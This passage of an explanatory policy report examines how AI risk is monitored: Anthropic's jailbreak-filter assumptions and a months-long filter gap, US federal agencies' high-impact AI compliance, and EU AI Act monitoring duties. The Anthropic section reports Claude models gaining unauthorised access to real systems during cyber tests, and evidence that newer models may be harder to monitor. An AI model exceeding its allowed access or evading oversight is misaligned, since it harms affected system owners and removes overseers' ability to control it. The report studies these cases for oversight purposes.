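| An attacker needs weeks or months of help | Reconsider if the threat changes significantly | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Publicly known universal jailbreaks are rare | Bug bounty, and searches of the deep and dark web (sites that ordinary search engines don't reach) | Outside hackers and threat intelligence firms | Ongoing, with over 100 active hackers a month |
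| Filters block the same content on every platform | Send identical test prompts to Amazon's, Google's and Anthropic's own platforms | An automated system | "Regular" batches |
| Deployed models still have their safeguards | Inventory of deployed models | Anthropic | "Periodically" |
| Customers exempt from the filters keep their access secure | Search for leaked credentials | Threat intelligence firms | Not stated |
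| Filters cover the right subjects | Consultation and internal tests | Outside experts and Anthropic | Not stated |
| The bounty pays enough for hackers to report what they find | Look for black markets and count active hackers | Threat intelligence firms and Anthropic | "Regularly" |

This list is better than most frameworks would produce because each entry is tied to a reason for believing the rating. It takes up just over a page in a report of more than 100 pages. Unlike the benefits agency's table, it has no alarm thresholds. It also doesn't name an owner for any check, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether "regularly" means every day or twice a year. Anthropic removed some details from the public version for safety reasons, so its internal list may be more exact.

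Only the jailbreak assumption includes a number, one day in five to ten. As of February, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had been publicly available since it launched the upgraded filters in May 2025. It acknowledged that its searches of private forums might have found nothing because the searchers couldn't get into the right ones. Jailbreaks reported by bounty participants and other outside testers took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped.

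Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring, in which slower, more accurate classifiers examine conversations afterwards. In 2025 it had described this as a possible way to find jailbreaks in real use, but it later decided that the results were not actionable enough. Giving this work less priority may be a sensible use of staff time, but it leaves the company more dependent on people choosing to report jailbreaks, which a real attacker would not do.

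### The platform that was missing from the list

The rating turned out to be wrong for a reason that none of the seven checks covered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's disclosure, in its next risk report in August, that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access and generated some 133 million exchanges.

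A software setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Anthropic had compared its filters across platforms, but the February list included only the three that customers use to reach the models. The company wrote in August that its earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It changed the February rating from "very low" to "low".

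Anthropic then used a Claude model to screen every message people had sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and about 378 came from safety testing, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 transcripts from the safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

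The 62 are reassuring, but the 30 are less so. They were sampled from 378 transcripts from testers, and by the rule of three, finding nothing concerning in 30 still allows up to 10% of the group, or nearly 40 transcripts, to be concerning. Misuse would also have been hardest to recognise in this group, because testers are supposed to ask dangerous questions. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job as a tester. A few people could have read all 378 transcripts in perhaps a week.

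A check based on total traffic would probably have found the gap, which averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, at once. Anthropic could count the exchanges handled each day by every model that requires the filters, subtract the number the filters examined, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeded the approved exemptions. Unlike an inventory of platforms, the total would include traffic from platforms that people had forgotten to list.

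Contractors at a few vendors also exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable. They had this access for several weeks, until Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and closed it the same day.

### When an assumption or a test expires

Other assumptions were reasonable when Anthropic made them but became weaker later. The February report also rated the risk of sabotage, in which a model tampers with the work of the organisation using it. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

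That kind of evidence lasts only until an incident happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, first reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests after a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating for this category of risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in such tests. It thought its original arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted to reflect the added uncertainty. A reassessment trigger should work this way, even though these incidents came from testing instead of ordinary use.

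The meaning of the change is less clear. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, and would have been inclined to choose "medium". Without at least a rough range of probabilities, no later event could show that "low" was wrong. Outside reviewers can sometimes see more than the published rating. Anthropic shared non-public evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the February report's section on AI taking over research and development. This evidence included an internal review of the report and some results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up AI research.

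Indicators also go out of date. Anthropic did not repeat the bioweapons planning trial for Opus 4.6, and its February report reused the result from Opus 4. This made sense for deciding whether the model needed the stronger safeguards, because Opus 4.6 already had them, but less sense for estimating residual risk, which depends on how much the model would help an attacker when a jailbreak works. If that help has doubled since Opus 4, the same filters leave more risk than before.

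By August, the problem had spread to other tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A test that every new model passes can't trigger an alarm, so the company needs to decide at what score it will replace each risk indicator, well before models reach the top of the scale.

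Cases of real misuse could fill part of the gap. In September, Anthropic (2026) published cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to estimate how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of each attacker's work. These cases are closer to actual harm than an exam score, but they include only the attackers Anthropic caught.

The people checking a model also need to see what it is doing. In its September system card, Anthropic took some test results as weak evidence that its newest model may be harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A company whose "low" rating depends on oversight should therefore retest whether that oversight works for each new model.

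Sometimes a developer changes the threshold itself. In February, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" a capable group of attackers, and the company judged that Opus 4.6 could not. By August, the threshold was whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may now give capable attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Those models might have met the February threshold.

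The new wording may well be better, since expert skill could be what limits such a project, and thezvi considers it a reasonable main scenario while worrying that it ignores others. But the benefits agency couldn't change its 1% baseline without the reviewer's agreement, and a developer changing a threshold for catastrophic risk needs at least as strong a check. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to oversee the company independently, can request an outside review of the risk reports. It did not request one for the August report, which is 186 pages long according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A reviewer with limited time could start with a one-page list of every threshold changed since the last report, showing the old and new wording and the models that would have crossed each.

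## High-impact AI in US federal agencies

AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks, but US federal agencies follow common rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management. On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced a Biden-era memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). OMB used the new memo to push agencies to adopt AI faster, but kept much of the earlier risk management and gave agencies a year to apply it to their riskiest systems.

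OMB defines an AI system as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include people's rights, health and safety, their access to things like housing, credit, jobs and government services, and critical infrastructure. OMB's memo also lists fifteen categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, police use of facial recognition, federal hiring and fraud detection in government services. An agency can overrule the presumption for a particular system if an official explains in writing why it doesn't meet the definition.

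Whether a system counts as high-impact depends heavily on the words "principal basis". The invented benefits agency's chatbot would fall into a presumed category, because it affects people's ability to apply for benefits. But the agency could argue that caseworkers decide every claim, so no decision rests on the chatbot's advice. The people it harms never apply, so there is no decision in their cases. Elsewhere in the memo, OMB recognises that AI can create risk when it "silently declines to take an action", but that passage is not part of the definition.

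### Seven practices and a seven-part assessment

For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, offer human review and appeals where appropriate, and collect feedback from users and the public. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using it.

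OMB wrote that AI risk policies should contain the fewest requirements necessary for responsible use, and that these must be "understandable and implementable". Its description of the impact assessment is about a page long. The last column of the table below gives suggestions for what a monitoring team could take from each part of the assessment.

| Part of the assessment | What the agency writes | Possible use in monitoring |
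|---|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | What the AI is for and how it compares with the existing process | A performance baseline |
| Data and model | What data the system relies on and whether they suit the purpose | An assumption to check when the data change |
| Potential impacts | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned mitigation | Harms and controls to watch |
| Reassessment | A schedule, and what to do after a significant modification | Reassessment triggers |
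| Costs | Direct costs and expected savings | A budget for the checks, if the agency includes them |
| Independent review | Concerns raised by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system | Weak points that deserve a check |
| Risk acceptance | The signature of the official who accepts the risk | Someone to tell when the risk changes |

### How the assessment connects to monitoring

Under a separate OMB requirement for monitoring, agencies must run tests and have people review the system periodically, where feasible. The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data, or its context of use. This requirement is broader than what the AI developers promised, since none of their frameworks included a process for finding new kinds of risk.

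However, the memo does not require each risk in the assessment to have its own monitoring item, or to have an indicator, an alarm threshold or an owner. An agency could list "eligible people lose their benefits" as a potential impact, monitor only the system's overall accuracy and security, and still argue that it had met both requirements. The independent reviewer would have to notice the gap.

Agencies can set their own requirements for planning monitoring before deployment. The inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) checks that each potential high-impact use has an effective monitoring plan, "clearly outlined prior to implementation", according to VA OIG (2025). The office has no AI deployed to the public, so this rule has not yet been tested on a public-facing system.

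The memo best connects the two documents through reassessment. OMB defines a significant modification as a change to the system, or to how and where an agency uses it, that makes earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. A new model version or a new group of users could qualify, but someone has to notice the change before it can prompt a reassessment.

OMB wants the official who signs the assessment and accepts the risk to be at the "lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose someone who is accountable for the results of the work. These officials know the work and can act quickly, but they may also be the people who most want the system to launch. The independent reviewer is meant to balance this. The official who signs must see the reviewer's comments, but the memo doesn't give the reviewer power to block the launch.

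It also doesn't require the official to state how much residual risk they are accepting. The official could sign a statement that "some applicants may receive wrong advice" without giving the monitoring team a limit to check, such as wrong advice in up to 1% of conversations.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices. The public can follow their progress through an annual inventory of federal AI, which excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 of them, or 12%, as high-impact.

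OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an agency to fill in nine risk management fields for each fully deployed high-impact use. Eight are multiple-choice or tick-box questions on subjects such as testing, monitoring and appeals. In the ninth, the agency describes the potential impacts and how it identified them.

The news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline. The table summarises some of the findings from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

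| Agency | Public record shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Nine fields filled in for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and four other uses moved out of deployment |
| Labor | One high-impact use, with all practices reportedly in place |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring protocols still in progress and the independent review unfinished |
| State | One high-impact pilot retired, and no information about appeals for the other two uses |
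| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | A records system reclassified as not high-impact, and one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reclassified as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory |

A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed two of them as unfinished. If the system was in full use, the memo required NASA to stop using it. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements.

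The missing updates matter more than the number of agencies suggests, because the Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) together had 169 of the 445 high-impact uses. DHS had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse, since agencies had a year's notice. Agencies had also been working on similar practices under the Biden-era memo since March 2024.

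DHS posted its update in July, more than three months late, with most of the risk management sections filled in. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) still judged in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

### How many uses had monitoring

OMB combined the agencies' inventories into one public file. An unofficial register built from it, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, gives these counts for the 445 high-impact uses:

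| Monitoring status | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 40 | 9% |
| In progress | 87 | 20% |
| No answer | 318 | 71% |

The register's current edition dates from August 2026, but its figures probably predate the deadline. VA says it has complied for all 90 of its deployed uses, but the register lists each safeguard as established for at most 47 uses across the government. The register's figures therefore seem to omit VA's answers.

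Many of the blanks were also legitimate, because OMB requires the nine fields only for fully deployed uses. The register lists 215 high-impact uses at VA, and about 94 of them were deployed before VA moved four out of that category. VA could therefore leave the fields blank for about 121 uses. If the register is missing VA's 90 later answers, adding them would cut the blanks from 318 to 228. The register's introduction describes seven in ten "agencies" as silent, but the figure refers to systems, including some not yet in use.

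Brookings's calculation is a better measure of the gap because it covers only deployed uses. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information. A use counts even if only one field is missing, and Brookings published the figure on 15 April, before some agencies had updated their inventories. The figure shows that agencies were far behind on reporting shortly before the deadline, but not how many lacked monitoring then or how many have it now. The next annual inventory should make this clearer.

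### Ways out of an assessment

If a high-impact system doesn't comply, the agency can complete the missing work or stop using the system. The memo also offers three ways to avoid some or all of the requirements. Each involves the chief AI officer, a senior official every agency must appoint.

| Way out | Condition | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification | The output is not a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects | For presumed categories, explain this in writing to the chief AI officer |
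| Pilot | The trial is limited in scale and duration, and people can opt out where possible | Have the chief AI officer certify the trial, and apply the practices where practicable |
| Waiver | Meeting a requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Write a risk assessment for the system, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year |

Agencies rarely use waivers, which involve the most work. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined 20 agency compliance plans. All but three described a waiver process, but no agency confirmed granting a waiver. By April 2026, the Energy Department had one in use at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The waiver covered the independent review of a document search tool that the department had already classified as not high-impact.

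Reclassification is easier and much more common. The 2025 inventory contains 110 uses that agencies decided were not high-impact, even though they fall in categories presumed to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. DHS alone listed 46 in its January inventory. The memo requires a public summary of each such decision, but OMB's reporting instructions set a publication deadline only for waivers.

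Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of the riskier ones kept their high-impact status, while 32 lost it. Another eight gained it. These figures don't suggest that agencies removed the status wholesale. Some of the 32 downgrades may reflect a change in the definition, from AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome to AI that was the principal basis for it. More than half were made on the ground that the AI was not the principal basis. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and one of the downgraded tools helps FBI field offices prioritise threats.

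Some downgrades are easy to defend. A general writing assistant like Copilot is unlikely to be the main basis for decisions about anyone's rights, unless staff start using it to assess people. The Small Business Administration (SBA) had a weaker case. Its managers said a pilot model that could flag pandemic loans as fraudulent was not high-impact, although fraud detection in government services is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact categories. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the agency's inspector general disagreed and noted that the pilot was missing from the inventory. SBA accepted a recommendation to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

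It is harder to say whether AI used in hiring is high-impact. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants generally isn't. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that the AI's output is not the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. OPM wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

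Quinn Anex-Ries of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) welcomed the clearer guidance but objected that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates can strongly influence who gets a job. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era policies, has suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to establish than whether it is a principal basis for the decision. Her test would cover many more systems, including some that hardly affect the result, so it would need a short screening stage to keep the workload reasonable.

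OPM's position also assumes that people review AI output independently, which could stop being true. A manager who spends two hours on 400 AI-written summaries of applicants has 18 seconds for each, which is hardly enough for an independent review. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). This is only one official's account, but staff shortages could weaken human review elsewhere too.

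An agency could track how long officials spend on each case and how often they depart from the AI's recommendation. If they accept nearly everything within seconds, the AI has become the principal basis for their decisions in practice, and the agency should reconsider the classification. But once an agency decides that a use isn't high-impact, the memo no longer requires it to monitor that use, so it may never collect this evidence.

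Agencies can misuse pilot status in a similar way. In its July update, DHS moved ICE's license plate tool back to pilot status without explanation, even though the tool had been operational since September 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that ICE also deleted all the tool's risk management answers. Customs and Border Protection did the same when it downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, also without explanation.

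### What a short status field can prove

In one of the nine fields, agencies report whether they have a process for ongoing monitoring. An answer of "established" shows that the agency claims to have one, but not what it measures, how often it checks or what it has found. A hospital could truthfully have given this answer for the Epic Sepsis Model if it regularly checked that alerts were reaching nurses' screens but never tested whether the alerts were right.

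The free-text field can add more detail, depending on who fills it in. DHS's July entry for an ICE translation tool named the supplier and described the risks and what ICE does to reduce them. Tom Bowman of CDT called it "what a good disclosure looks like". The same entry showed that the tool, which ICE uses in immigration interviews, had been in operation since June 2025. The previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed, so the disclosure came about a year late.

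Several of VA's entries for health care tools are more formulaic. According to Air Force Times, they state that inaccurate outputs could contribute to clinical or operational impacts if nobody detects and corrects them, and that providers receive training and oversight. Those statements would apply equally to a tool for colonoscopies and one for breast exams. An entry for a colonoscopy tool could name the main danger, for example that the tool misses a growth and the doctor relies on it, and explain how VA counts such cases. ICE's license plate entry had even less detail before the deletion, with every safeguard field marked "in-progress".

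There is still a good case for short public fields. Staff can answer them in minutes if the agency has done the work. Unlike a long assessment kept in an agency's private files, the answers are open for anyone to compare across agencies and over time. Reporters noticed the unfinished work at NASA and the deleted answers at DHS by making such comparisons. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that the January inventory also revealed problems with Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE agents use to identify people by their faces and fingerprints. The app had been in use since May 2025 without a completed impact assessment or finished monitoring protocols.

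The main weakness is that agencies describe their own work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has recommended that DHS verify the accuracy of its inventory submissions, and listed that recommendation as open. The inventory fields also give agencies an incentive to downgrade systems from high-impact. An agency that honestly reports unfinished monitoring invites criticism and is supposed to stop using the system, but it can avoid having to answer by downgrading the system.

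OMB could reduce that incentive by keeping the old answers visible after a downgrade and requiring a one-sentence reason. It could also add two short fields for the date and main result of the last monitoring check. Staff could fill these in almost as quickly as the existing fields, but the answers would be much harder to copy from one system to the next.

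## The EU AI Act's link between risk management and monitoring

US agencies can argue that hiring software isn't high-impact. The EU's AI Act leaves less room for that argument because it lists recruitment as a high-risk use. A provider can still claim that its system poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons and register the system. It can't make this claim if the software profiles people, as software that ranks job applicants normally does.

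The Act also connects risk assessment to monitoring more directly than OMB's memo does, because it requires providers to evaluate risks again using data from after launch. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed this duty for hiring software until December 2027.

To see how the duties fit together, suppose a software firm sells a program that scores job applications and ranks the applicants. Fifty employers, including a city council, use it, and each receives 300 applications a year. The firm is the provider and the employers are deployers.

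### What the provider does before launch

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, *Article 9* describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that lasts for the system's whole life. The provider has to:

1. identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
2. estimate the risks of intended use and of foreseeable misuse;
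3. evaluate other risks, based on data from monitoring after launch;
4. adopt measures to deal with the risks.

If monitoring shows that the program ranks people with career breaks too low, the firm has to evaluate that risk even if nobody thought of it before launch. On a strict reading, the measures in step 4 have to address only the risks found in step 1. But a risk that monitoring has revealed is known by the next review, so this limit probably makes little difference.

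The provider must also judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, though the Act doesn't define "acceptable". Before launch, it has to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set in advance. For example, the firm might allow the program's shortlisting rates for equally qualified test applicants to differ by at most two percentage points between age groups. The firm could also use this limit as an alarm threshold after launch, but the Act doesn't require this.

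The Act sets two further duties that prepare for monitoring. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, to help the provider and the deployer spot risks and follow how the system operates. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks, and how to collect and interpret the logs.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, an employer's recruiters may be so short of time that they interview the top ten applicants without reading any applications. Better instructions may help a little, but the provider can't hire more recruiters, so someone at the employer has to assess that risk.

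### What the employer does during use

Under Article 26, employers that use the program must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. They must also tell applicants that the program helps to assess them.

The employer has to monitor the program "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the provider can include a monitoring list in those instructions. The provider could ask each employer to count applicants and shortlisted applicants by age group every quarter, send in the totals, and call a named person if the gap between age groups exceeds a stated limit.

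The employer's reporting duties depend on what it finds. It must send the provider routine information only "where relevant". If it has reason to think that using the program as instructed may put people's health, safety or rights at risk, it must stop using the program and tell the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately and then the authority.

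### The council's rights assessment

The city council must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the program. *Article 27* requires one from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to write one, although data protection law may require it to assess the risks to applicants' privacy and other rights.

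The assessment has six parts, which the council might fill in like this:

| Part | The council's answer |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | The program ranks applications for office jobs, and two recruiters decide whom to interview |
| For how long and how often | Two years, about 300 applications a year |
| Who is likely to be affected | All applicants, especially older people and people with disabilities |
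| Specific risks of harm | The program ranks people with career breaks too low |
| Human oversight | A recruiter reads every application before rejecting it |
| What happens if the harm occurs | The head of personnel suspends the ranking, and rejected applicants can ask for a review |

The council has to describe how it would respond to the harm, but none of the six parts requires it to specify an indicator or alarm threshold for detecting it. The complaint procedure could bring in some evidence, but a rejected applicant can't see how the program ranked everyone else. The council could also track how often its recruiters depart from the ranking, as with federal officials who review AI output. For example, it could measure the share of interview invitations that go to people outside the program's top ten.

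The council must update the assessment if it considers any of the six answers to have changed. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or one the provider has already carried out. Reusing an assessment saves work, but 50 employers have different recruiters and applicants, so a shared document could easily leave out the risk of rushed recruiters.

### Who holds the data

*Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its life. The European Commission's consolidated version also specifies that these data "may be provided by deployers" or may come from other sources. For the ranking program, the evidence is spread out:

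| Data | Who normally holds them |
|---|---|
| Test results and the history of model versions | The provider |
| Logs of scores and rankings | The provider if it hosts the program, otherwise the employer |
| Recruiters' departures from the ranking | The employer |
| Interview results and later job performance | The employer |
| Complaints from applicants | The employer first |
| Results across all 50 employers | The provider, if the employers send them |

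Employers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short for an employer that wants to know whether highly ranked applicants do well in their first year, because it needs the original scores a year later.

If the employers send nothing back, a provider that hosts the program can still monitor the scores and rerun its own tests. It might notice that average scores had fallen after a model update, but it could not tell whether recruiters had stopped reading applications or whether the people the program favoured did the job well. The provider would then have to base its Article 9 risk evaluation mostly on evidence it had before launch.

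It would also be hard to say who had broken the law. The employer could argue that its routine figures were not "relevant", and the provider could argue that it had asked for them. A provider that never asked would be in a weaker position, because the Act requires it to collect data actively. The Act also requires the provider and the supplier of an underlying AI model to have a written agreement on information and technical access, but Articles 26 and 72 do not require a similar agreement between the provider and its customers. The two sides can include one in the sales contract.

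Some employers may not realise they have a monitoring duty. An adviser who helps deployers prepare for the Act describes a common misconception that these duties are "the vendor's job" (*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals). One adviser's experience with clients doesn't show how widespread the misconception is.

### Why one employer's figures are not enough

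The employer's strongest duties begin when it has reason to suspect a risk, but it will often have too few applicants to see one in its own figures. Suppose the program shortlists 20% of applicants under 50 but only 15% of equally qualified applicants over 50. An employer with 240 younger and 60 older applicants a year would shortlist 9 older applicants on average, instead of the 12 expected under equal treatment. A difference of three people could easily be chance, and a standard significance test would detect the gap in only about one year in eight.

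If five employers pooled their figures, the test would detect the gap about half the time, and with all fifty it almost certainly would. A real gap might still reflect differences in qualifications, so the result would be a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination. Only the provider is in a position to run the pooled test, but it needs the employers' routine totals, and the Act requires employers to share these only "where relevant".

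Ethnicity and disability are harder to check than age because EU data protection law gives them special protection. The 2026 amendment allows deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers, to process such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. The employer may not give anyone else access to the data and must delete them once it has corrected the bias, if not before. So it can't send the provider a list of applicants with their ethnicity, but it could probably send totals for groups large enough that nobody can identify a person in them. The amendment doesn't require anyone to run such a check.

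### Serious incidents

For hiring software, the most relevant kind of serious incident is a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination at work. This is part of the definition that European Commission (2025) quotes in its draft guidance on incident reports. Under *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or probably did. The latest dates depend on the harm:

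| Incident | Deadline after becoming aware of it |
|---|---|
| Breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

If the firm learned on 10 May that its program had discriminated against older applicants at the council, it would have until 25 May to report this. If the same bias had affected applicants in several EU countries, it could count as a widespread infringement, and the deadline would be 12 May. Two days is very little time to analyse a statistical pattern, but the first report is allowed to be incomplete.

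After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. This is a second way that live use informs the risk assessment. The provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so a provider that updates its model often should keep a copy of each version. The authority must inform the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, and take appropriate measures within seven days.

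These deadlines, like the state deadlines for AI developers, help only if someone notices the incident. Discrimination in a ranking may be visible only in pooled figures, so a provider that doesn't receive those figures may never have anything to report.

The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on reporting serious AI incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a report form that September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A final version does not appear to be public yet.

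### What the 2026 amendment changed

The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. Under the original wording of *Article 72*, the Commission was to adopt a binding template for the plan, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The amendment removed the Commission's power to do this and instead requires it to adopt guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The template is voluntary, according to the amendment's introduction.

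The amendment left Articles 9, 26 and 73 unchanged but delayed the start of most duties for high-risk systems. The delay for hiring software was 16 months.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance and template for the monitoring plan are due |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for hiring software and other listed uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
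| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The dates for the monitoring plan and incident reports are less clear. The amendment postponed the sections containing Articles 9 to 27 but not the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* therefore gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reports, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats both articles as already applicable to AI in certain regulated products.

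But the Act exempts systems that were on the market before the high-risk duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If this exemption covers the monitoring plan, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants today doesn't yet need one under the Act. This seems the better reading for hiring software, since the plan is meant to check compliance with requirements that don't apply until December 2027.

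The exemption could also last well beyond the delay. If the firm sells one copy before 2 December 2027 and doesn't change the design, it can keep selling the same model to new customers after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements. The council's program would have to comply by August 2030 if the firm intended it for public authorities, but a program intended only for private employers might never have to. Ranking software that relies on a language model will probably change too often to stay exempt for long. Even so, the rule gives providers a reason to describe a change as minor, much as US agencies have a reason to classify a system as not high-impact.

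### Rights-assessment template and standards

The EU's AI Office must also produce a questionnaire template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, but the Act sets no deadline. The Commission was still preparing the template when it proposed the amendment in 2025, and it doesn't appear to have published a final version since. The council must complete this template and send it to the authority, whereas the monitoring template is voluntary. The amendment allows the council to refer to its data protection assessment, or copy in the relevant parts, instead of writing the same answers twice.

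Technical standards could give providers more certainty than either template. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a provider who follows one complies with the legal requirements it covers. One of the EU's main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties was that the standards were late.

The first harmonised standard under the AI Act arrived in October 2026, when the EU's Official Journal listed EN 18286:2026, on quality management for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Providers therefore still had no harmonised standard for risk management under Article 9. In November, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards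 for AI*, 2026).

### Should the monitoring template be binding?

A binding template would make plans easier to compare. An authority that supervises ten hiring programs could see which providers collect figures from employers and which rely on their own tests. A binding template would also give providers more legal certainty about which elements a plan must contain. With voluntary guidance, a provider can follow the template and still not be sure that its plan is good enough.

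The EU's lawmakers gave more weight to flexibility, with the stated aim of letting providers adapt monitoring to their own organisation and setting common conditions only where "strictly necessary". A fixed list of elements could force a firm with five employees to answer questions meant for a maker of medical devices. Providers might also fill in every box without thinking about their own systems.

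The burden on small firms is a weaker objection than it seems, because a firm without a compliance department may find filling in a form easier than writing a document from scratch. The amendment lets small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger companies, submit simplified technical documentation, but those that do must use the Commission's form. Since the monitoring plan is part of that documentation, small firms may end up with a fixed format while large companies write their own.

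Formulaic answers are a problem, but a free format doesn't prevent them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs wrote near-identical statements about different medical tools in a field that allowed free text. A question such as "How many employers sent you figures last quarter?" is much harder to answer with a stock phrase, whether or not the form is binding. The lawmakers offered no evidence on how either kind of template affects monitoring quality.

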